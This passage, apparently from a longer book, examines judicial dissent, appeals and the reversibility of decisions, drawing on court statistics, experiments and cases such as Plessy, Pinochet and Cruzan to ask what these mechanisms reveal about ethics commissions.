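About two-thirds of U.S. Supreme Court decisions come with at least one dissent or concurrence, according to *Dissent and Legitimacy in International Criminal Law* (Combs, 2022). Judges on the European Court of Human Rights write them about as often, and Germany's constitutional judges have been allowed to write them since 1970. France's Constitutional Council publishes none. When Kelemen surveyed Europe's constitutional courts in 2013, those of Austria, Belgium, Italy and Luxembourg also kept dissents secret. The EU Court of Justice doesn't reveal how many judges voted each way.

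Defenders of secrecy worry that published dissent weakens a court's authority. In 1905 an American critic, William Bowen, complained that divided courts expose "the amateurish uncertainty of the judicial mind." The political scientist Daniel Naurin makes the point more sympathetically. He argues that courts tell the losing side it lost because the law required it, not because the judges chose that result, and that this is hard to believe when four of the nine judges think the law required the opposite. Norway's Supreme Court also feared for its reputation and resisted publishing its judges' individual opinions for more than four decades, until 1863.

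Supporters of publication answer that secrecy only hides the disagreement. The American justice William O. Douglas thought that confidence based on understanding lasts longer than confidence based on awe. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later served on the same court, added that an impressive dissent makes the majority's writer clarify the majority opinion before it is published. After decades of communist rule, Czech lawmakers wanted judges to be able to protect their personal integrity by saying publicly that they disagreed.

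If secrecy works as Bowen hoped, it does so by misleading people, who trust the ruling more because they don't know that some of the judges thought it was wrong. A better defence of secrecy is that it can protect judges from the governments that appoint them.

### The judicial trilemma

The American scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack set out this defence in 2017. They argue that an international court can fully have at most two of three values: independence, accountability and transparency. Independence is judges' freedom to decide cases on the facts and the law. Accountability is an outside check on the judges, usually a decision about whether to reappoint them. Transparency means that outsiders can find out how each judge voted.

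If a judge's government can read her dissents and refuse her another term, she has a reason to vote as it would like if she wants to keep her job. Secret votes remove the threat because the government can't tell how she voted. A single fixed term also removes it because there is no reappointment to withhold. A court that keeps both reappointment and published dissents has to rely on its judges' courage. Dunoff and Pollack claim only that this design puts judges under pressure, not that they give in to it.

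| Court | Can judges serve another term? | Can outsiders see who dissented? | What the court gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Supreme Court | No, they serve for life | Yes | Accountability |
| German Federal Constitutional Court | No, one twelve-year term | Yes, if the judge writes a dissent | Accountability |
| European Court of Human Rights | No, one nine-year term | Yes | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Yes, after nine years | Yes | Some independence |
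| EU Court of Justice | Yes, after six years | No | Transparency |
| French Constitutional Council | No, one nine-year term | No | Accountability and transparency |

Some reforms fit this logic well. In 1970, Germany introduced both published dissents and single twelve-year terms. The European Court of Human Rights had published dissents for decades before its member states replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms in 2010.

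Members of the French Constitutional Council cannot serve a second term, so they don't need secrecy to protect their chances of reappointment. France could publish dissents without making them less independent in this respect, so only the argument from authority can justify its secrecy.

The EU Court has a partial substitute for dissents. Before the judges decide a case, an official called an Advocate General may publish a signed, non-binding opinion on how they should rule. Maurice Lagrange, who drafted the original court's statute, recalled that France proposed the office partly to compensate for the ban on dissents. If the judges rule differently, readers have a full argument against the ruling without learning how any judge voted. However, Advocates General also serve renewable six-year terms, so the arrangement moves the pressure onto them.

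According to *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, Gleider Hernández and several others objected that the trilemma's three values are a selective list, and that it draws attention away from political issues that matter more to particular courts. The trilemma also uses "accountability" in a rather narrow sense. A judge who fears for her reappointment answers to a government, which may be a party to the case, and hardly at all to the public.

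The same pressure can affect an ethics commission. In 2004 the White House did not renew the term of Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist on the President's Council on Bioethics who had sided with the minority on research cloning. Blackburn thought her views were the reason, but the chairman, Leon Kass, denied it. Either way, the remaining members could see that a member who had disagreed publicly had lost her seat.

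### Whether dissent weakens a decision

Bentsen (2019), in *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions*, tested the argument from authority on 1,085 Norwegians drawn at random from the population register. They read about three imaginary Supreme Court rulings on whether children may stay in Norway if the government deports their parents, whether employers may read messages on company phones, and whether quarrelling neighbours must try mediation before they sue. Some people read only the outcome, some also read that the court was unanimous, and some also read that it had split three to two. They all then said how acceptable they found the ruling.

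People who read about a split court were nine percentage points more likely to accept the ruling on children than people who were told nothing about the vote. Bentsen thinks the split suggested to them that both sides had been heard. But the nine-point difference was the only one of six such comparisons to reach statistical significance. Unanimity also seemed to raise acceptance of the ruling, by five points, so the gap between a split court and a unanimous one was about four points, which chance could easily produce. The experiment is good evidence that a split does little harm to public acceptance, but weak evidence that it helps.

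People's existing opinions mattered far more. Among those who knew nothing about the vote, people who disagreed with the ruling on children were 53 points less likely to accept it than those who agreed.

American experiments have found mixed effects of dissent on public acceptance of court rulings. James Zink and colleagues found in 2009 that unanimity increased support for Supreme Court rulings described in mock newspaper articles, even among readers who disliked the result. Michael Salamone found in 2014 that a split decision made opponents of a ruling on workplace privacy more willing to accept it, though opponents of a less interesting ruling on contracts preferred unanimity.

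Readers of an imaginary ruling don't have to act on it. Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen studied what governments did after real judgments by the European and Inter-American courts of human rights. Both courts depend on governments to pay compensation or change their laws, and governments fail to comply with many judgments. In *The Dilemma of Dissent* (2020), Naurin and Stiansen report that governments were significantly less likely to comply with judgments that included a dissent. They explain that people who benefit from a judgment use it to press a reluctant government to act, which is harder when a dissent makes the judgment look less like settled law.

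That is plausible, but judges probably split most often over cases that are legally doubtful or highly contentious politically, and governments would resist many of those judgments even if no judge dissented. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the type of violation, but not for everything that made a case hard. A better test would compare similar cases that happened to go to panels with and without a frequent dissenter.

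Dunoff and Pollack (2022), in *The Road Not Taken*, found instead that dissents in general had little systematic effect on whether people saw a court as legitimate. They compared the International Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the EU Court of Justice, drawing on court records, well-known cases and interviews with sixteen current and former judges of the two European courts. One of the cases was the European Court of Human Rights' 2005 ruling that Britain could not impose a blanket ban on prisoners voting. The judges split twelve to five, and Britain resisted the ruling for years. Yet three academic articles on the dispute that Dunoff and Pollack cite do not discuss the dissents.

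In their view, a pattern of dissents that suggested bias did damage legitimacy. Combs mentions research on the European Court of Human Rights, where a government with no judge of its own on a case may appoint one for that case only. The research found strong signs of national bias in these temporary judges' separate opinions, so their dissents may reflect who appointed them more than the law.

### The cost in time

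Combs is much more critical of dissent, but writes about unusual courts, the international tribunals that try people for genocide and war crimes. At the four main tribunals, 78% of the final appeal judgments came with a separate opinion, either a dissent or a concurrence. Judgments with at least one separate opinion took an average of 216 days from the end of the hearings, compared with 135 days for the others. After allowing for guilty pleas and the length of the judgment, Combs estimates that separate opinions add about a third to the waiting time. The true effect may well be smaller, because hard cases produce both delay and disagreement, and length is only a rough measure of how hard a case is.

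Separate opinions also gave lawyers more to argue about. Combs counted 187 arguments on appeal that relied on one. The appeal judges discussed 117 of these and accepted 21, or 18%. In a random sample of arguments that relied on majority opinions, they accepted 43% of those they discussed. Combs concludes that most of the extra work is wasted. But as Combs acknowledges, only majority opinions are law in these courts, so lawyers who relied on dissents were bound to lose more often. Twenty-one successful arguments may also matter a good deal when defendants face decades in prison.

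Combs also argues that dissents damage the legitimacy of these tribunals, partly because people already complain that the trials take too long. That may be true, but Combs did not measure legitimacy, as he did the delay.

### Why judges stay silent

Some disagreement never reaches the public, even where the law allows judges to publish it. *I Have Spoken and Saved My Soul* (Vartazaryan and Paulík, 2026) reports interviews from 2023 with nine of the fifteen judges of the Czech Constitutional Court. The court's judges vote in secret and may write a dissent, but don't have to.

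Vartazaryan and Paulík sort the judges into fans, haters and strategists. One fan had written or joined a dissent after every "no" vote and thought that fairness required it. One hater, who had been an ordinary judge for years, said that dissents undermine the court's authority and that the majority's decision should be final. The strategists wrote a dissent when they thought it might change the law, or when they had time.

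Several judges also admitted to writing dissents out of frustration. One called dissent "a safety valve so that we can all work together." Letting judges vent may be good for a court, but a reader can easily mistake an angry dissent for a strong one.

Court rules can also discourage judges from dissenting. Czech judges decide most cases in groups of three, and about 94% of those decisions dismiss a complaint as inadmissible, which requires all three to agree. These dismissals set no precedent, but if one judge refuses to agree, the court must write a full judgment, which is binding. A judge who expects to lose may therefore go along with a dismissal to avoid a precedent she dislikes, and the judges who care most about an issue can have the strongest reason to do so. One judge admitted to having done this.

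*Disagreement on a Bench* (Paulík and Vartazaryan 2024), an earlier statistical study of the same court, found that busy judges wrote fewer separate opinions and that complex or controversial cases had more of them.

All nine judges brought up one case in which the majority left the dissenters almost no time. The court had struck down part of the election law eight months before an election, after one judge had held on to the case for three years. The president of the court announced the ruling the next day. Four dissenters complained in writing that they had been given nineteen hours, and the judges later agreed to allow at least a week. People outside the court could see that the complaint was reasonable without understanding election law.

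### Harlan's dissent

People who defend dissent nearly always mention *Plessy v. Ferguson*. In 1890 Louisiana required railways to carry Black and white passengers in separate carriages. Homer Plessy challenged the law by sitting in a white carriage, and in 1896 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to one. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in dissent that "our Constitution is color-blind." He predicted that the ruling would prove as harmful as the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which had denied that Black Americans could be citizens. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), all nine justices held that states could not segregate their schools.

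Almost everyone now thinks Harlan was right. Antonin Scalia, a justice who admired dissents, found it comforting that when the court makes a terrible mistake, "at least some of the Justices saw the danger clearly." The dissent's effect is less clear. It encouraged the lawyers who fought segregation, but the *Brown* opinion doesn't cite it. Chief Justice Earl Warren worked hard to make *Brown* unanimous, because he expected Southern states to resist and didn't want to give them a dissent to quote.

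Harlan's example is also weak evidence about whether dissenters tend to be right, because people remember it for having turned out well. Suppose a court issues five thousand divided decisions and later reverses 2% of them for reasons unrelated to the quality of the dissents. A hundred dissents will still look prophetic. To learn anything about dissenters, we would also have to count the other 4,900.

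In 1898 Harlan joined a less admirable dissent, which argued that Wong Kim Ark, who was born in San Francisco to Chinese parents, was not an American citizen. He was presumably as sincere as he had been two years earlier, but hardly anyone celebrates him for this one.

The few researchers who have studied large numbers of dissents found little sign that they become law. Combs counted nearly 300 separate opinions at the criminal tribunals, almost 4,500 pages in all, and found that later judgments almost never cited them and even more rarely adopted their views. Those tribunals may be too young to show the long-term effect of dissents, since *Plessy* stood for 58 years before it was overturned. But Dunoff and Pollack also found little evidence that dissents become later majority rulings, and their comparison includes the International Court of Justice, whose records, with its predecessor's,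 go back to 1922. They did find that dissents help to develop the law in other ways.

A dissent is not proved right just because a later court adopts it. Two justices dissented in 1973 when *Roe v. Wade* recognised a right to abortion, and a majority overturned the ruling in 2022. Anyone who thinks *Brown* proved Harlan right because a later court agreed with him should say the same about the dissenters in *Roe*. Most people would say it about only one of the two cases, which suggests that they are relying on their own moral views rather than on the later vote.

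A dissent can have a definite effect without anyone having to decide who was right. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tyre factory, learned late in her career that the company had long paid her less than men in the same job. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that she had sued too late. Justice Ginsburg read a sharp dissent aloud, and within two years Congress changed the law, which it could do without settling which side had read the old one correctly.

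### What a dissent tells someone who cannot judge the merits

Naurin thinks expert committees face the same dilemma as courts, because outsiders will find them less convincing if their members disagree in public. That is probably true, but being less convincing may not be a bad thing on a moral question. A minister who becomes less confident after learning that four of nine advisers dissented has a more accurate idea of how open the question is.

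A dissenter's recorded reasons can also show whether the disagreement is about facts or moral principles. If the dissenter on the dialysis committee says that the patient is depressed, the hospital can ask a psychiatrist, but if she says that nobody may ever choose to die, no specialist can settle the matter. The three dissents to the Warnock report showed which parts of its advice rested on moral judgments that some members did not share.

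Checking whether the majority answered an objection takes less skill than judging whether the answer is correct. A minister can list the dissenter's main points and look for a reply to each in the majority's report. If the majority doesn't address the objection that looks strongest, she has good reason to ask why before she accepts the advice. But a majority can reply to every point and still be wrong, and a dissenter can pad a weak case with many small objections.

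It also helps to know how often a member dissents. Between 2013 and 2023 the Czech judge Radovan Suchánek wrote or joined separate opinions in 73 of 9,185 decisions, and Tomáš Lichovník in 6 of 8,530. Lichovník's separate opinions were much rarer, so each was a better sign that something about the case was unusual, though not necessarily more likely to be right.

A report without a dissent is harder to interpret than one with a dissent. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that at least one member of a commission privately rejects its advice. If members who disagree always say so, the absence of a dissent reduces that chance to zero. If only one in five commissions with a disagreeing member would publish a dissent, because members are busy, loyal or hoping for another term, the chance falls only to about 26%. If the commission never publishes dissents, the chance stays at 30%.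 A commission can make the absence of a dissent more informative by requiring every member to sign either the report or a dissent, and by giving them all enough time to write one.

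## Appeal: what a second look can find

A dissenter can only explain why a decision is wrong. Someone who appeals asks a second body to re-examine the decision, and that body can usually change it.

In 1975 Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher, applied to run the recreation programme in Bessemer City, North Carolina. The four men on the hiring committee voted for Donald Kincaid, a recent graduate, and the one woman voted for Anderson. Anderson sued. A federal trial judge found that she was the better candidate and had lost because of her sex, and the city appealed.

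The judges in an appeal hear no witnesses and work from the trial record, which consists of the transcript, the documents and the trial judge's rulings. The losing side has to state its grounds, which are the particular mistakes it thinks the trial judge made, and it can usually raise only points it raised at the trial. Bessemer City argued that the trial judge had misread the evidence, and complained that he had asked Anderson's lawyer to draft the detailed findings.

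The appeal judges then apply a standard of review, a rule that sets how far they must respect the first decision. They can affirm the decision, reverse it, or remand the case, which means sending it back for the first judge to redo something. They can also dismiss an appeal without considering whether the judge was right, for example because it was filed too late. In Anderson's case, three appeal judges reversed the first decision. The Supreme Court reversed their ruling in 1985 because they had weighed the evidence themselves instead of applying the proper standard, so Anderson won in the end.

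### How far to trust the first judge

The committee chose Kincaid because the trial judge had decided a question of fact. American appeal judges may reverse a trial judge's finding of fact only for clear error, meaning that after reading all the evidence they have a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. If the evidence fits two accounts and the judge believed one of them, they must accept that account even if they would have believed the other. The Supreme Court's main reason for this rule was that the trial judge had watched the witnesses and heard their tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out.

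Appeal courts do not defer in this way to trial judges' rulings on the law. In *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991), a nursing student sued a Rhode Island college that had made her withdraw because she had not lost enough weight. The trial judge predicted that the state's courts would treat her agreement with the college like a commercial contract, in which someone who has done nearly everything she promised counts as having kept her side. The appeals court deferred to him because he worked in the state and knew its law. The Supreme Court told the appeals court to decide the question afresh, or de novo. The justices reasoned that a trial judge has to rule while running a trial, whereas appeal judges have more time, better briefs and colleagues to discuss the question with.

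Appeal judges decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge. Oldfather (2012), in *Universal De Novo Review*, calls this rule "as unexamined as it is familiar", and notes that the only justification law students usually hear is a vague suggestion that appeal judges are more competent. Uniformity may be a better reason, and it would hold even if appeal judges knew no more law than trial judges. If every trial judge's reading of a statute deserved deference, the same statute could mean different things in neighbouring courtrooms.

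The law also leaves many choices to a judge's discretion, such as how long a sentence should be. Brian Gall sold ecstasy for a few months as a student, then stopped, and was running a building business when prosecutors charged him. The sentencing guidelines recommended at least thirty months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation. An appeals court found this far too lenient. In 2007 the Supreme Court restored the sentence, because appeal judges may overturn such a choice only for abuse of discretion. They may not reject a sentence within the reasonable range just because they would have chosen a different one.

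In fresh review, the reviewer assumes that the question has one right answer and that they are at least as well placed to find it as the first decision-maker. In clear-error review, the reviewer also assumes one right answer, but trusts the person who saw the witnesses. In review for abuse of discretion, the reviewer assumes that several answers are acceptable.

It is hard to say which standard of review suits a moral question. Someone reviewing the dialysis committee's decision about the dying man could decide afresh if only the arguments on paper matter. There may be more reason to defer to the committee if its members understood what he wanted better from meeting him than a reader could from their notes, or if reasonable committees could go either way. Whoever chooses the standard has to take a position, which nobody can check, on whether the moral question has a single right answer.

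Courts sometimes choose a standard of review because they think one kind of mistake is worse than another. *Fructifying the First Amendment* (Reid 2019) describes free-speech cases in which appeal judges drop their usual deference and decide for themselves whether, for example, a publication is obscene. Appeals courts disagree about whether to do this only when the speaker lost at trial or also when the speaker won. Reserving independent review for speakers who lost will help some of them without putting any speaker's win at risk. That makes sense if wrongly silencing people is worse than wrongly letting them speak, which is a normative question. Zobrosky proposed a similar independent check on the facts in other constitutional cases, to prevent unjust denials of rights.

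### Faults that anyone can point to

Appeal judges can find some faults in a case without having a view on how it should have been decided. Law360 (2026) reports that in March 2026 a New York appeals panel reversed a man's conviction for possessing a weapon because he never got the chance to explain why he wanted a new lawyer. The panel did not have to decide whether he was guilty.

A conflict of interest is another such fault. In November 1998 Britain's highest court, then a committee of the House of Lords, ruled by three votes to two that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, had no immunity from arrest. Pinochet's lawyers then learned that Lord Hoffmann, one of the three judges in the majority, chaired a charity belonging to Amnesty International, which had argued against Pinochet in the case. Nobody showed that this had influenced Hoffmann's vote, but other judges set the ruling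 aside. Seven judges reheard the case and decided, six to one, that Pinochet could be extradited, though on far fewer charges.

Contradictions are also easy to find but can be harder to correct. An American jury acquitted Betty Lou Powell of possessing cocaine with intent to sell it and of conspiring to do so, but convicted her of using a telephone to help commit those crimes. In 1984 the Supreme Court let the conviction stand, partly because nobody could tell which verdict was the mistake. The jurors might have wrongly convicted her, or they might have thought her guilty of everything and shown mercy on the more serious charges.

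All these are procedural errors, or faults in how a body reached its decision, while a substantive error is a wrong answer. In Gall's case the Supreme Court told appeal judges to look first for procedural errors, such as a failure to explain the sentence, and only then to consider whether the sentence itself was reasonable.

Courts usually excuse a procedural error as harmless if it could not have affected the result. They can often judge this when the question is whether someone robbed a bank, because the other evidence may be overwhelming. But if a commission on embryo research ignored a serious argument about twins, whether the omission was harmless depends on how good the argument is, and a reviewer may be no better than the commission at judging that. On a moral question, it seems wiser to treat a serious procedural error as reason enough to send the decision back, as courts already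 do when a judge was biased.

The first body may then repair the fault and give the same answer. In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, because the SEC's stated reason did not support it. The SEC reissued the order with a different reason, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Still, the SEC had to commit to a reason that people could use against it later.

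### Infallible because final

Jackson's best-known remark comes from *Brown v. Allen* (1953). Four Black prisoners sentenced to death in North Carolina for crimes against white victims said that racism had tainted the selection of their juries, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen*. State courts had rejected their claims, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether federal judges could reconsider those claims. It ruled that they could, but the prisoners still lost. Two of them lost because their lawyers had completed an appeal to the state's highest court one day after the sixty-day deadline. North Carolina executed all four men that year.

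Jackson agreed with the result but disliked the idea of federal judges retrying state cases. He wrote that a court reviewing another's decisions will always reverse some of them, because judges on different courts have different outlooks, and that reversal "is not proof that justice is thereby better done." He called the justices "infallible only because we are final" and said that a super-Supreme Court, if there were one, would overturn many of their own reversals.

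A decision is final when no further appeal within the system is possible. In the United States, most cases end well below the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) reports that the Court heard arguments in only 68 cases in each of the 2023 and 2024 terms, and lists questions on which the appeals courts contradicted each other in 2025. Until the Supreme Court takes up such a question, opposite answers can both be final, each in its own part of the country.

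Arithmetic supports Jackson. If a question has two possible answers, and a trial judge and an appeals court each find the right one with probability 0.6, independently of each other, they will disagree 48% of the time. When they disagree, the appeals court will be right half the time. Both figures are the same if each is right with probability 0.4. An appeal settles disagreements better than chance only if the second body is the better judge. If the appeals court is right with probability 0.7 and the trial judge with probability 0.6, the appeals court is right in about 61% of their disagreements.

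### Who reviews the reviewer?

The regress argument against appeals is that if a trial judge's decision needs checking because judges make mistakes, so does the appeals court's decision, and so does the decision of whoever checks that. Adding another level of review only moves the problem up, because the last level still goes unchecked.

Federal appeals courts do have an extra level of review. Three judges usually decide a case, and the full court can then rehear it "en banc". Hellman discusses the view that the three judges are agents of the full court, so a majority of the full court has enough reason to step in if it thinks they almost surely erred. This view justifies the full court's power without assuming that the full court is wiser. Full courts rarely use the power. In the year to September 2025, they made 42 of the 24,318 decisions on the merits listed in U.S. Courts' *Table B-10*.

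People who think appeals improve decisions usually mention the number of judges first. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) observe that higher courts almost always have larger panels, and they call the belief behind this "widely-shared, naive". Under the jury theorem's assumptions, if three appeal judges and a trial judge are each right with probability 0.6, the appeal panel will be right in about 55% of its disagreements with the trial judge. That is a small improvement, and it becomes a loss if the judges are more often wrong than right. Discussion among the judges may also help, but *Deliberation and Strategy* warns that such claims are hard to test.

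Time is a more plausible advantage, since even a minute's pause seemed to reduce bias among Liu's Chinese judges. But appeal judges are busy. According to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*, they decided 76% of those 24,318 cases without oral argument, and 86% in unpublished rulings, which do not bind later panels. The Supreme Court sometimes hurries too. In *The Term of the Summary Reversal*, Vladeck counts eight cases in which it had already reversed a lower court without full briefing or argument in the term that began in October 2025, compared with two in the whole previous term.

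By the time of an appeal, the lawyers also know which points decided the case, and each side has a strong incentive to expose the weak steps in the other's argument. This scrutiny works less well when one side has no lawyer. U.S. Courts reports that people without lawyers filed half of all new federal appeals in the 2025 fiscal year.

Finally, sympathy or dislike should affect appeal judges less because they never meet the parties, though in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, legally irrelevant facts about the defendant still swayed the American judges, who were deciding an appeal on paper. Witnesses are also harder to assess without seeing them testify, which is why appeal judges defer to trial judges about them.

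A second look can be useful despite the regress. A second proofreader finds misprints that the first one missed, even though nobody checks the second, because anyone can recognise a misprint once it is pointed out. The same is largely true of a judge's tie to one of the parties. But nobody can confirm in this way that the New Jersey judges were right about Quinlan's respirator and Judge Muir was wrong. On such questions, more judges and more time help only if they make people more likely to be right about morality, and nobody has managed to measure whether they do.

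### What reversal rates measure

A minister might still hope to learn how often judges go wrong by counting how often higher courts reverse them. U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* gives reversal figures for the federal appeals courts, and Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* and Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics* (2026) give them for the U.S. and Texas supreme courts.

| Reviewing court | Decisions counted | Share reversed |
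|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals courts, year to September 2025 | All appeals decided on the merits | 7.9% |
| The same | Criminal appeals | 7.5% |
| The same | Private civil appeals, excluding prisoners' petitions | 11.5% |
| U.S. Supreme Court, 2024–25 | Decisions it affirmed or reversed | 74.6% |
| Texas Supreme Court, 2025–26 | Argued cases | 75.8% |

Because the Supreme Court chooses its cases, these figures do not mean that appeal judges are nine or ten times as careless as trial judges. Four justices have to vote to hear a case. In a recent year the Court received 3,856 filings and heard argument in 73 cases, according to Wichita Liberty's *2025 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*. Justices who think a ruling is correct have little reason to take it up, unless they want to settle a disagreement between lower courts. Empirical SCOTUS (2025) warns that the argued cases do not represent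 the Court's wider work.

A reversal rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The Supreme Court reversed 47 decisions in its 2024–25 term. Some came from state courts, but even if all had come from the federal appeals courts, they would be only about one in 500 of the decisions that the federal appeals courts make on the merits in a year.

Comparing courts by their reversals is no safer. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) reports that the US Supreme Court reversed all four cases it took from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and ten of the thirteen it took from the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Fifth Circuit had the lower reversal rate but more than twice as many reversals.

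The appeals courts' reversal rates are low partly because these courts, unlike the Supreme Court, cannot choose their cases and so receive many hopeless ones. They also have to uphold some findings of fact they would not have made, and the official count treats a partly reversed decision as affirmed. The reversal rate can therefore be low even when appeals judges disagree with the lower courts a good deal.

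Reversal rates can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's mistakes. In Washington, D.C., the share of criminal appeals counted as reversed rose from 30% to 87% in a year. President Trump had pardoned hundreds of people convicted over the attack on the Capitol when he took office in January 2025, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts. The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, then ordered judges to dismiss cases as moot, meaning that there was nothing left to decide, as in *United States of America v. Glenn Allen Brooks* (2025). Such orders probably explain most of the jump. They also distort the national figure for criminal appeals, which rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. Without Washington, it fell from 5.6% to 5.4%.

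A falling reversal rate can also mean that judges have learned what their reviewers want. Lawyers told Law360 that Supreme Court justices found fault with appeals courts less often in the 2025–26 term, probably because appeals judges were becoming more attuned to the Court's conservative majority. Predicting what the reviewer will decide helps a judge avoid reversal, but it makes the judge more likely to be right only if the reviewer is right.

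Political cases show how much a judge's outlook can matter. Axios' *Trump's appeal court judges have backed him 92% of time* (2026) reports a New York Times count in which trial courts ruled for Trump's policies 25% of the time in 2025, appeals courts 51% and the Supreme Court 88%. Case selection may account for part of the difference, since opponents can choose where to sue and the government can choose which defeats to appeal. It less easily explains why judges Trump had appointed voted for his policies 92% of the time and Democratic appointees 27%. The percentages are equally consistent with higher courts correcting biased trial judges, as Trump's supporters can say, and with bias in the higher courts, as his opponents can say.

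### Commissions without an appeal

Ethics commissions usually have no formal appeal. Someone who objects to a report cannot require a second body to read the evidence, respond to the objections and say what was wrong. In 1994 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, recommended funding some research on embryos created for the purpose. President Clinton rejected that part of the advice in a short statement that December. Because the panel only gave advice, he could do this without showing that it had made a mistake, whereas an appeals court that reverses a trial judge normally has to identify the judge's mistake.

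Commissions face public criticism instead, which is in some ways more searching than an appeal. Critics have no deadline, can object on any grounds, and need not have taken part from the start. Bayer and Brody could attack the President's Commission for opposite faults, and Smajdor could question promises that scientists made decades earlier. But a commission does not have to reply, and it may have disbanded by the time the best objection appears. Legislators can reject its advice, but they vote on the policy, and many will support or oppose it for reasons unrelated to how well the commission argued.

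Research ethics committees are an exception. If one committee turns down a British researcher's study, the researcher can ask a second committee to review the same application. The second committee has the same rank as the first, but if it approves the study, the study goes ahead because the approval came later.

A government could allow limited appeals against its commissions' reports without setting up a higher moral authority. A few outsiders could hear complaints that a report contradicted itself, left a serious objection unanswered or failed to disclose an interest. They could ask the Nuffield Council, for instance, how it had guarded against any influence from Wellcome, which paid for its review of the fourteen-day rule and also funds developmental biology. The outsiders could send a report back but not change its recommendation. They would still have to decide which objections were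 serious, which is partly a judgment about the merits. They would have less discretion if they considered only objections that someone had put to the commission in writing before it reported, much as appeal judges refuse to hear most arguments that lawyers did not make at trial.

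## Reversibility: decisions that can be undone

A final decision need not be permanent. Courts sometimes overrule their earlier decisions, legislatures repeal laws, and Parliament may yet replace the fourteen-day limit on embryo research. When nobody can verify that a moral decision is right, there is an obvious reason to prefer one that people can undo.

Legal reversibility is somebody's power to change a rule, and practical reversibility is how far they can undo the effects it has already had. A rule is often much easier to reverse in one sense than in the other. In 1919 Americans added a ban on alcoholic drinks to their Constitution, and to remove it they needed two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states. That took until 1933, but bars then reopened almost at once. The British Parliament could have abolished hanging at any time with an ordinary Act, but it could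 not have undone the executions already carried out.

A patient's death after doctors withdraw treatment is the extreme case, because no later decision can even partly undo it. This was one reason the U.S. Supreme Court let Missouri demand clear evidence of what Nancy Cruzan wanted. Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued that if a hospital wrongly keeps feeding a patient, someone may still correct the mistake when new evidence or a new treatment appears, whereas a wrong decision to stop "is not susceptible of correction". The decision to keep feeding Cruzan was later reversed, when a Missouri judge let the feeding stop on new evidence. She died in December 1990, six months after the Supreme Court's ruling.

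Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that wrongly continuing treatment also does lasting harm, because it prolongs an existence the patient would have found degrading and distorts how her family will remember her. Cruzan had been unconscious for nearly eight years when she died, and her parents could not get those years back. Rehnquist was right that death rules out more options than delay does. But anyone who calls continued feeding the safe choice has already made a normative judgment that the harms Brennan described are smaller.

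### Overruling a precedent

A court can overrule a precedent, an earlier decision that judges follow in similar cases, by declaring that it was wrong and is no longer law. In 1940 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, by eight votes to one, that a school could expel two Jehovah's Witness children who refused on religious grounds to salute the flag. It overruled that decision in 1943, by six votes to three. Between the two rulings, other schools expelled many more Witness children, and mobs attacked Witnesses in several states. The second ruling let the expelled children return to school, but it couldn't undo the attacks.

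Three of the six justices in the 1943 majority had voted the other way in 1940. That is some evidence that the justices had learned something, because the same people had considered the question twice. When the court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, none of the justices who had decided it were still serving, and three of the five who voted to overrule it had joined the court since 2017. The new members may have been wiser than the old ones, but the change could equally reflect who was president when seats fell vacant. Anyone can check how far a reversal came from justices changing their minds and how far from new appointments, without knowing the right answer about compulsory flag salutes or abortion.

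High courts seldom overrule themselves. The political scientist David Schultz counted 145 constitutional precedents that the U.S. Supreme Court reversed between 1789 and 2020, a period in which it decided 25,544 cases after oral argument. That is about one reversal for every 176 decisions. This figure is not an error rate, because many of those decisions did not involve the Constitution, and nobody asked the court to reconsider most of the others. The count also leaves out the ways judges can weaken a precedent without reversing it, such as by repeatedly distinguishing later cases from it. From 1898 to 1966, Britain's highest court held that it could not overrule itself and that only Parliament could correct its mistakes.

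Courts have good reasons to be reluctant to overturn their own rulings. People sign contracts and plan their lives around them, and two people with the same claim shouldn't get different answers merely because one sued a year later. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that it is usually more important that the law be settled than that it be settled right. But he made an exception for constitutional rulings, because a legislature cannot correct those by passing an ordinary law. On this view, a court should be more willing to correct its own mistakes when others are less able to correct them.

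### Review dates and moratoria

A court can reconsider a rule only when somebody brings a suitable case, but a legislature can set a date in advance for doing so. France's bioethics legislation of July 1994 required Parliament to re-examine it within five years. The revised law of 2004 also set five years, and those of 2011 and 2021 set seven, so the next review is due by August 2028. The three reviews so far finished about five, two and three years late. Parliament could take longer because the old law stays in force until a new one replaces it. Parliament has also changed the law between reviews. In 2013, it replaced the general ban on embryo research with a system of permits.

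Britain used a stronger device than a review date when it abolished hanging for murder in 1965. The Act was due to expire in July 1970 unless both Houses voted to keep it, which they did in December 1969. An expiry date puts the burden on people who want to keep a rule rather than on those who want to change it. MPs had four years of murder figures before they voted, though they could not learn from any figures whether the state may execute a murderer.

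A moratorium suspends an activity for a time without settling whether to allow it. When the U.S. Congress set up the National Commission in 1974, it also stopped federal funding of most research on living fetuses until the commission had reported. That pause ended in 1975, but another lasted much longer. From 1975, researchers who wanted federal money for work on IVF needed the approval of a national ethics board. The board's charter lapsed in 1980 and nobody appointed a new board. Although nobody had voted for a ban, the government could not fund the research for thirteen years, until Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

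### What a review is worth

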